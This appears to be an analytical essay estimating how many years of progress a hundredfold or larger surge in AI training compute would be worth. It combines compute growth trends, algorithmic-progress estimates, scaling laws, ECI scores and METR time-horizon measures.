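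This may be a real slowdown, but the uncertainty about Astra's training compute is too large to tell. If Astra used 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, growth since GPT-4 would be 4.5-fold a year. Sevilla also told Filan to expect developers' unreleased models to be two to four times larger than their public ones. An estimate that starts from the largest public model therefore overstates a surge by roughly five to ten months at fivefold annual growth. Growth of 4.5-fold a year remains a reasonable central choice, with threefold as a plausible low case.

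### Whether rising budgets belong in the trend

All of these rates include budgets that rise steeply every year. If spending had stayed flat, progress would have come only from better price-performance, which Epoch AI estimates improves 1.35-fold a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. At that rate, a hundredfold jump equals about 15 years of progress, or 12 to 21 years across the interval. The newer rate of 1.49 gives 11.5 years.

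On this measure, the jump passes the ten-year mark that AI Impacts uses for a moderate discontinuity, though not always after the delivery delay is subtracted. With a two-year delay, the jump equals 13 years of progress if the trend is 1.35-fold a year, but only 9.5 if it is 1.49-fold. Without a delay, a hundredfold jump reaches ten years whenever the chosen trend is slower than about 1.6-fold a year. AI Impacts has no rule for choosing the trend and says it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate past progress.

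There is a good case for dividing by the slower trend. Measuring how much progress money can buy requires a comparison in which spending stays constant. The observed trend is the product of a spending boom, so dividing by it makes a new surge look small. The boom also cannot continue for long. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compares fourfold annual growth in training compute with some of the fastest expansions of other technologies: mobile phone adoption (twofold a year at its peak), solar capacity (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold).

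Developers are also running out of room to grow within the existing supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of the world's AI chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if that spending only doubled each year, it would exceed the current output of the world economy in about seven years.

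The argument for dividing by the observed trend is that a surge should be measured against what would otherwise have happened, and rivals are not going to freeze their budgets next year. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both have contracts for more capacity, and much of the construction is under way.

The slower trend would also count the field's ordinary growth as a discontinuity, which makes it of little use for telling a surge from ordinary growth. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute behind the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 1.35-fold a year, that growth would have taken 31 years. It took roughly six, so it would count as a discontinuity of about 25 years.

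The observed trend is the better choice for a surge in the next two or three years. Price-performance is the right comparison for estimating what the whole boom since 2012 has bought, or for a future in which budgets have stopped rising.

### A trend that slows down

Real budgets will probably do something in between, rising quickly for a while and then more slowly. If frontier compute grows by a factor *g*<sub>1</sub> a year for *T* years and by *g*<sub>2</sub> a year after that, a surge large enough to outlast the fast period is worth

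years of trend = *T* + (ln *M* − *T* ln *g*<sub>1</sub>) / ln *g*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the ordinary frontier grows fivefold a year for two more years. A hundredfold run would then be four times larger than the frontier. If growth drops to 2.5-fold a year, rivals need another 1.5 years to close the gap. If only price-performance keeps improving, at 1.49-fold a year, they need 3.5 years. These would be the net leads from a surge that took two years to deliver, compared with 0.9 years if growth had stayed at fivefold. The net lead depends on growth both before delivery, when rivals cancel out part of the surge, and afterwards, when they close the remaining gap.

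Forecasts of the slowdown differ on its timing and depth. Epoch AI projected from OpenAI's spending in mid-2025 that a single developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if the existing trend continued, but around 2035 once longer construction times were included. It also said training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if developers shifted more of their compute into training. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. If fivefold annual growth slowed that much, measured in orders of magnitude per year, a hundredfold jump would equal 9 to 11 years of growth.

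The median scenario in Epoch AI's 2025 projection leads to a similar number. Investment in the hardware for the largest run reaches $200 billion in 2030 and then grows by only 20% a year. With price-performance improving by 30% a year, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. A hundredfold jump starting in 2030 would then be worth slightly more than ten years, but it would cost about $20 trillion at that year's prices. A tenfold jump would cost $2 trillion and be worth five years. Slower growth makes a given multiple worth more years, but the high budgets that cause the slowdown also make large multiples too expensive.

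### The trillion-dollar project at today's pace

In the early argument about a secret trillion-dollar project, dividing four orders of magnitude by the 2018 trend gave slightly under four years. Even in 2018, there was reason to expect that rising costs would end that trend. Carey pointed out that year that the largest experiment cost around $10 million and that even the American government was unlikely to spend more than $200 billion on one. At the growth rate of the time, costs would reach $200 billion in five to six years. They would reach $20 billion, where Carey assumed private companies would stop, in about four. Carey presented these as upper limits, and the fast growth stopped long before reaching them.

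At 4.5-fold annual growth, the same 10,000-fold jump is worth 6.1 years, with a range from 5.7 years at fivefold growth to 6.6 at fourfold. The 6.1-year figure is more than 50% higher than the original answer but still short of a ten-year discontinuity, which would require growth below about 2.5-fold a year.

Dividing by the growth of spending gives too high a figure, even though the project's size was in dollars. Spending grows 3.5-fold a year, which would give 7.4 years. But chips get cheaper while budgets rise, so rivals would match the project's compute well before they matched its cost.

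### Checking Epoch AI's two-year lead

Epoch AI's published claim about a national project offers a test of the net-lead formula. Epoch AI estimated that the project's training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, due by the end of 2027, would be about two years ahead of schedule. It took xAI's Grok 3 as the frontier model, which used 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 1/500 as much compute.

If compute grows fourfold a year, a 500-fold increase takes 4.5 years. At fivefold growth, it takes 3.9 years. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, about 2.9 years before the end of 2027, so the net lead is 1.6 years at fourfold growth and 1.0 at fivefold. The table includes the lower and higher figures from Epoch AI's two methods of estimating the compute.

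| Size of the run, FLOP | Multiple of Grok 3 | Net lead at fourfold growth | Net lead at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 300 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 500 | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 750 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

Two years is therefore right for the largest run and the slowest trend. Epoch AI appears to have reasoned this way, since it compared the project with its earlier report on whether fourfold growth could continue to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of the decade. Counting from July 2025, when the estimate came out, also gives two years for the 500-fold run at fourfold growth, but this treats Grok 3 as new when it was already five months old. With Epoch AI's current figure of fivefold growth, the claim should have been about one year.

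Even that slightly overstates the lead. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, as Sevilla explained to Filan, while the project's deadline is for the end of training. GPT-4 came out about seven months after it finished training. A similar wait would cut the lead at fivefold growth to about five months, unless the government used the model as soon as it was ready.

Since then, the frontier seems to have fallen behind both growth rates. Starting from Grok 3, growth of fourfold a year would have led to a run of 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026, and fivefold to 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, both well above the estimate for Astra. If the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year from Astra, a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP at the end of 2027 would be 1.6 to 2.5 years ahead, not allowing for the time between training and release. Epoch AI's estimate of two years is in the middle of that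 range, but only because the rivals' largest known run is smaller than the trend predicted.

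## Allowing for algorithmic progress

The conversion so far has counted only operations, as if each one will achieve as much next year as it does today. But developers keep finding better methods and data, so rivals need fewer operations each year to match a surge.

Let *a* be the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given result each year. The effective compute of frontier runs then grows by *g* × *a* a year, and the net lead becomes

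net lead = (ln *M* − *d* ln *g*) / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

If *g* is 4.5 and *a* is 3, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A hundredfold jump that arrives at once is then worth ln 100 / ln 13.5, or 1.8 years of progress, compared with 3.1 years when only operations are counted. With a two-year delay, the figures are 0.6 and 1.1 years.

The lead shrinks because the surge adds only hardware, while training methods are improving too. A year after the surge, the rivals' runs are 4.5 times larger and their methods three times more efficient, so they can match a run 13.5 times the size of their old ones. After two years, their runs are only about 20 times larger, but they can match one 182 times the size. They therefore overtake the hundredfold run before the end of the second year.

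The delay term contains *g* but not *a*, because the project can adopt new methods while it waits for its chips. Each year of delay therefore shortens the lead by about seven months instead of a full year, provided the run uses the best methods available when it starts. The hundredfold run in the example would be only 0.2 years ahead if its methods were a year out of date, and would finish about three months behind the trend if they dated from the spending decision two years earlier. A secret government project could easily end up using outdated methods if companies kept their newest ones from it.

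The same correction lowers the earlier estimates. The trillion-dollar project's 10,000-fold jump is worth 3.5 years rather than 6.1. Epoch AI's national project, measured from Grok 3, would be 0.6 to 0.9 years ahead at the end of 2027, rather than 1.0 to 1.6. The largest change is in a world where budgets have stopped rising and compute grows only through better price-performance. A hundredfold jump there is worth 3.1 years if methods still improve threefold a year, rather than 11.5.

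### How researchers estimate effective compute

Measuring *a* directly would mean training models with old methods at modern scale, which nobody does. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred it from published results instead. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its size and its training data:

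*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants fitted to results.

To this, Ho and colleagues added time. They assumed that a model published in year *Y* behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it really has:

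effective *N* = *N* × e<sup>*n*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

effective *D* = *D* × e<sup>*m*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year, and *n* and *m* are the yearly rates at which methods improve their use of parameters and data. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so ln *a* = *n* + *m*. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

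The researchers found 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with enough published detail, all scored on standard collections of text. They used at most three from any one paper and compared about 90 versions of the equation. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes *a* slightly less than 3. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to values of *a* from about 64 down to 1.5.

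If the central rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain, on top of a roughly millionfold increase in physical compute. Ho and colleagues advised caution about this estimate because they did not directly observe a gain even half that large in their data. They also warned that some methods may help only in large training runs.

Because α and β are fixed in their equation, a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. The team also tried versions in which the exponents change over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the savings depend on scale.

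The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's objection that this could make the estimated growth rate much too high or too low, and that true growth might be nine times slower. It calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### The sixtyfold estimate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, reached a far higher number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its estimate is higher because it measures something different, how quickly developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it.

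The method sets a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it finds the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to reach each score fell. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025.

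The median threshold gives a 16-fold fall each year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each threshold gives 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. The thresholds in this average give falls from 8.6-fold to about 30,000-fold. The most extreme one starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less compute about a week later, too soon for the field's methods to have improved tenfold. Removing Grok 3 and one other very large model lowers the average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16. After weighing this against other research, MIRI settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

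Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba suggest that the high figures are not just an artefact of line-fitting. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall about fortyfold a year.

Catching up is so fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A later model can therefore benefit from compute that isn't counted in its own total. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that newer models may be better tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, replace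 some training compute with extra compute when they are used.

The net lead compares a surge with what the frontier would have reached without it. The catch-up rate is too high for this comparison because there is no stronger model to copy at the frontier. That rate is more relevant to how long the developer behind the surge could keep its advantage. Rivals that can use the new model and train on its answers may match it much sooner than the net lead suggests, but if the developer keeps the model secret, they have to rely largely on their own research.

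### Loss and useful work

Even at the frontier, *a* depends on what counts as the same result. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining loss, but after pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at mathematics or programming with little effect on how well it predicts text. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) accepted a figure of threefold a year for loss but guessed 4.5-fold for useful tasks such as writing software.

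Epoch AI later gave a higher estimate, with a best guess of tenfold a year for all training and an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says its estimate might change from day to day. Part of the gain since 2023 came from the shift to reasoning models, which by one estimate had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A single shift of that kind can make progress look very fast for a year, even if that rate doesn't last.

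Estimates of *a* can also include gains that come from money and compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the field gains about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure may count some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But *g* measures the operations that a training run actually performs, so it already includes the recovery, and *a* should include only savings in the number of operations.

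### Better data or better models

Statistical estimates like these don't show where the gains come from. To find out, Patel and Han (2026) trained models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb is much larger, and its text was filtered for usefulness by software.

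Patel and Han then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss on a fixed text would have been unfair when the models were trained on different data.

At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined reduction of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

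This is well below 3, but the largest run in the experiment was about a hundred million times smaller than a frontier run. Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different split at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a lot, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes in model design also did little for small runs but made large ones possible, for example by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips.

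Another small-scale comparison gives almost the same rate. Seven years after GPT-2, a small open model called Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests a rough breakdown of sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running them more efficiently and eightfold from data. Excluding hardware, the gain is a hundredfold, or 1.9-fold a year.

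If much of the progress comes from data, a surge may be worth slightly more than the formula implies. Redwood Research points out that developers can spend money to accumulate purchased data and human-made training tasks, much as they accumulate chips. The formula assumes that a surge buys only chips. A developer that spent some of the money on data could make some gains before its rivals, rather than at the same time.

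### What the disagreement does to the lead

The table puts the different rates into the formula, with *M* at 100 and *g* at 4.5.

| Estimate | What it measures | *a* | Years of trend | Net lead after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | operations only | 1 | 3.1 | 13 months |
| Patel and Han | small models, public data and recipes | 1.9 | 2.1 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 | 7 months |
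| Redwood Research | useful tasks | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10 | 1.2 | 5 months |
| MIRI, median | catching up with existing models | 16 | 1.1 | 4 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | catching up with existing models | 57 | 0.8 | 3 months |

The estimates of *a* differ by a factor of 30, but the resulting years of trend differ by less than a factor of three because the formula uses only the logarithm of *a*. After a two-year delay, the highest and lowest results are six months apart. Someone estimating a surge would usually gain more from determining its size and delivery date more precisely than from refining *a*.

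For algorithmic progress at the frontier, a factor of 3 a year is reasonable, if somewhat low, and 10 is a reasonable high case. A hundredfold jump is worth about 1.8 years at the lower rate and 1.2 years at the higher one.

### A possible speed-up in 2026

Those estimates rely mostly on models from before 2026, and new figures from OpenAI suggest that pretraining has since improved much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on unseen text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

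Loss depends on effective compute, which combines *g* and *a*, so we can't tell from the record which of them rose. The earlier period also seems to have been unusually slow. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing 13.5-fold a year before 2026, and loss fell in proportion to its logarithm, a sevenfold speed-up would mean growth of about a hundred-million-fold a year, which is not believable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training.

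In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation for the steep fall that doesn't assume a lasting change in the pace of research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and then used computing capacity it already had. If so, much of the fall is a delayed gain that OpenAI can't repeat every year.

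The record also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for overall capability. If effective compute has permanently started to grow faster, a surge is worth less time. If *g* and *a* both sped up and effective compute grew at twice the old rate in orders of magnitude, a hundredfold jump would be worth about 11 months.

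### Methods that work better at scale

A scale-dependent algorithm gives larger efficiency gains in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. In his made-up figures, it might save 10% of the compute at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but 75% at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

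The main evidence for real effects of this kind comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design Transformers replaced from 2017 on. They trained both at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the Transformer and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with compute. To match the Transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower loss.

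The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. Correcting the balance between model size and data cuts it another 3.7-fold, and this saving also grows with scale. All the other changes they counted, including newer ways of encoding word order and mixture of experts, together contribute only a further 2.6-fold. The combined saving is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

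Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a few old ideas becoming more useful as training runs grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* considers a case in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. Efficiency relative to LSTMs would have kept rising every year without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the efficiency of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

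This affects a surge because a surge makes the run larger. It brings forward whatever gains come with size, and rivals only get them later, when their own runs have grown. Suppose the measured efficiency gain rises in proportion to *C*<sup>*s*</sup>. Multiplying compute by *M* then multiplies effective compute by *M*<sup>1+*s*</sup>, and the formula becomes

net lead = (1 + *s*) × (ln *M* − *d* ln *g*) / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

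The measured exponents supply a value for *s*. A tenfold larger Transformer run reduces loss as much as an LSTM run 10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or 24, times larger. That makes *s* equal to 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or 0.39. The example also needs these assumptions:

- *g* is 4.5, and *a* is 3 when measured against an old method such as the LSTM.
- The exponents still hold at the frontier.
- All other progress helps equally at every scale.
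- The surge and its rivals have the same methods on the day its compute is ready.

Frontier runs grow 4.5-fold a year, so the scale effect alone contributes a factor of 4.5<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.8, to the measured threefold gain. New methods contribute the remaining factor of 1.7. A hundredfold jump is then worth 1.39 × 1.8 years, or 2.5 years. After a two-year delay, the net lead is 0.9 years instead of 0.6.

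If bigger runs caused all of *a*, the answer would return to 3.1 years, the same as with no algorithmic progress, because the surge would already have produced every gain that its rivals were going to make.

The second assumption is a big one, because a frontier run is about ten orders of magnitude larger than the experiments, which took three days on eight graphics cards. The extrapolated total is also very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, holding the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the gain, originally 3,360-fold, ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The same changes affect the worked example much less, moving its answer only between 2.2 and 2.7 years.

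### Measuring from one year to the next

Whether the extra factor applies depends on how *a* was measured. Davidson argues that companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods, so old ideas can inflate the result only slightly. Davidson was writing about AI systems that rapidly improve their own software while their hardware stays fixed, but the argument is also relevant to surges.

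In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains its best model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Its researchers extend the curve for the 2025 methods and find that the old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the 2026 model, so they conclude that methods improved about 3.3-fold. They could also test the new methods in a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match that smaller model, the gain at constant scale is only 2.5-fold.

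Davidson uses the lower figure for a world with fixed hardware. The higher one is right for a surge, because the rivals' runs keep growing. If the company had used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, a tenfold jump, it would have matched its 2026 model exactly a year early. The simple formula also gives one year when *g* is 3 and *a* is 3.3. Multiplying by 1 + *s* would count the benefit of scale twice.

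The extra factor therefore applies to estimates that compare today's models with much older methods, as historical fits over long periods partly do. A year-to-year figure from inside a company would need no correction, but companies don't publish such figures. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses that companies calculate them this way. If so, a hundredfold jump would equal 1.2 years of progress.

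Scale-dependence matters more if budgets stop rising. When only price-performance improves, by 1.49-fold a year, rivals' training runs grow slowly, so rivals gain little from methods that need scale. Under the worked example's assumptions, they would need 6.0 years to match a hundredfold jump, about twice the 3.1 years given by the simple formula. Even this estimate assumes that researchers keep finding new methods at the old pace with little new computing for their experiments.

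## From compute to measured capability

The results so far show how long rivals would take to match the effective compute of a surge, but not how much more a model could do with that compute. The original argument assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. How well that assumption holds depends on the measure of capability.

### The power law for loss

The assumption works best for pretraining loss. The reducible loss is the part above *E*, the floor in the equation from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. If developers increase model size and training data in balance, it falls roughly as a power of training compute *C*:

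reducible loss = *K* × *C*<sup>−γ</sup>

*K* is a constant, and γ is a small exponent that researchers fit to results. If γ is 0.05, a hundredfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 100<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.79, a cut of about 21%. A tenfold rise cuts it by 11%, and halving the reducible loss takes about a millionfold rise. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 on small Transformers, and at that value a hundredfold rise would cut the reducible loss by 35%.

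Each tenfold rise in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gains slowly shrink. If the reducible loss starts at 1 and γ is 0.05, four successive tenfold rises remove 0.109, 0.097, 0.086 and 0.077. Over the two orders of magnitude in a typical surge, the gains are close enough to treat as equal.

But equal reductions in loss need not bring equal gains in usefulness. Suppose an AI system makes a fatal mistake in 1% of the steps of a task, and a hundredfold surge cuts this rate by 21%, the same proportion by which the loss falls. Its success rate rises from 90% to 92% on ten-step tasks, which few users would notice, and from 37% to 45% on hundred-step tasks. On 500-step tasks it nearly triples, but only from 0.7% to 1.9%. Real mistake rates may not fall in proportion to the loss, but the example shows how the same improvement can look trivial or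 large depending on the length of the task.

### Restating a surge in ECI points

Benchmarks are closer to what users want from a model, but each covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

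score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates better models from worse ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models without using release dates or training compute. The resulting capabilities still rose in a roughly straight line over time, and also with the logarithm of training compute.

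That supports the premise, but later models have better methods as well as more compute. To separate the two, the team looked within three families of Meta's Llama models, where models of different sizes share the same methods and data. Within a family, the relationship is

capability = *k* × ln *C* + constant

The values of *k* for the three families were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. A hundredfold surge therefore adds 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the team's scale and score 130 and 150 on ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points and the surge adds about 18. The lowest and highest values of *k* give 13 and 22 points. In Epoch AI's table of scores, 18 points is close to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and Grok 4, from July 2025.

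This conversion assumes that the line continues far beyond the Llama models, which date from 2023 and 2024. The table of scores gives some reason to doubt this. Llama 2-70B has ten times the parameters of Llama 2-7B, was trained on the same amount of text, and scores 19 points higher. Llama 3.1-70B is almost nine times larger than the 8B version and scores about 10 points higher. But Llama 3.1-405B, which is nearly six times larger than the 70B version, gains less than 3 points. If this pattern is real, each tenfold increase in scale adds fewer points than the last. The scores are too uncertain to tell, because the index relies on very different benchmarks at the two ends of its 90-point range, and the uncertainty intervals for the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap almost completely.

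Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so an estimate in points should be labeled with the version it uses.

### Restating it in time-horizon doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a unit that most people will find more intuitive than points on an index. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time a person needs to do it. The model's time horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

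Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their scale predicted METR's results fairly well:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The constant at the end cancels in a comparison of two models, so a difference of 0.77 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.77), or about 17. That is slightly more than four doublings (three to five across the values of *k*). One doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points.

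This step adds its own assumptions, because the formula comes from models released up to 2025 and describes METR's tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and that the people timed on them had little prior context, like new employees. Models do worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the inferred one. Four doublings on METR's tasks may therefore be fewer doublings in an actual job.

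Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises unusually steeply, among longer tasks.

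The best current models have reached the limit of what the older task set can measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, almost as many as a hundredfold surge would produce. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. A hundredfold surge starting from 12 hours would raise the horizon to about 200 hours, well above that limit.

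*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results and adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

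When estimating the effect of a surge, it is safer to count doublings of the time horizon than to predict its length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the measurements of how long people took on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

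### How much a year of trend contains

Dividing the surge's gain, in points or doublings, by the yearly rise on the same measure gives its value in years. In the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, frontier models gained 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points, so a hundredfold surge equals 1.4 years of progress. The effective-compute formula gives the same answer when compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 5.9-fold. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the team derived its estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year, from the same scores and the same *k*.

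But the team found that the yearly rise increased from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024. Epoch AI later put the acceleration at 90%, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons starting in October 2024. A single break in a trend is weak evidence, because the team's detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average even on artificial data with a constant pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) was a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted held-out results, mainly from the following six months. Progress had sped up on ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

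The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that AI may not have improved as much at other kinds of work.

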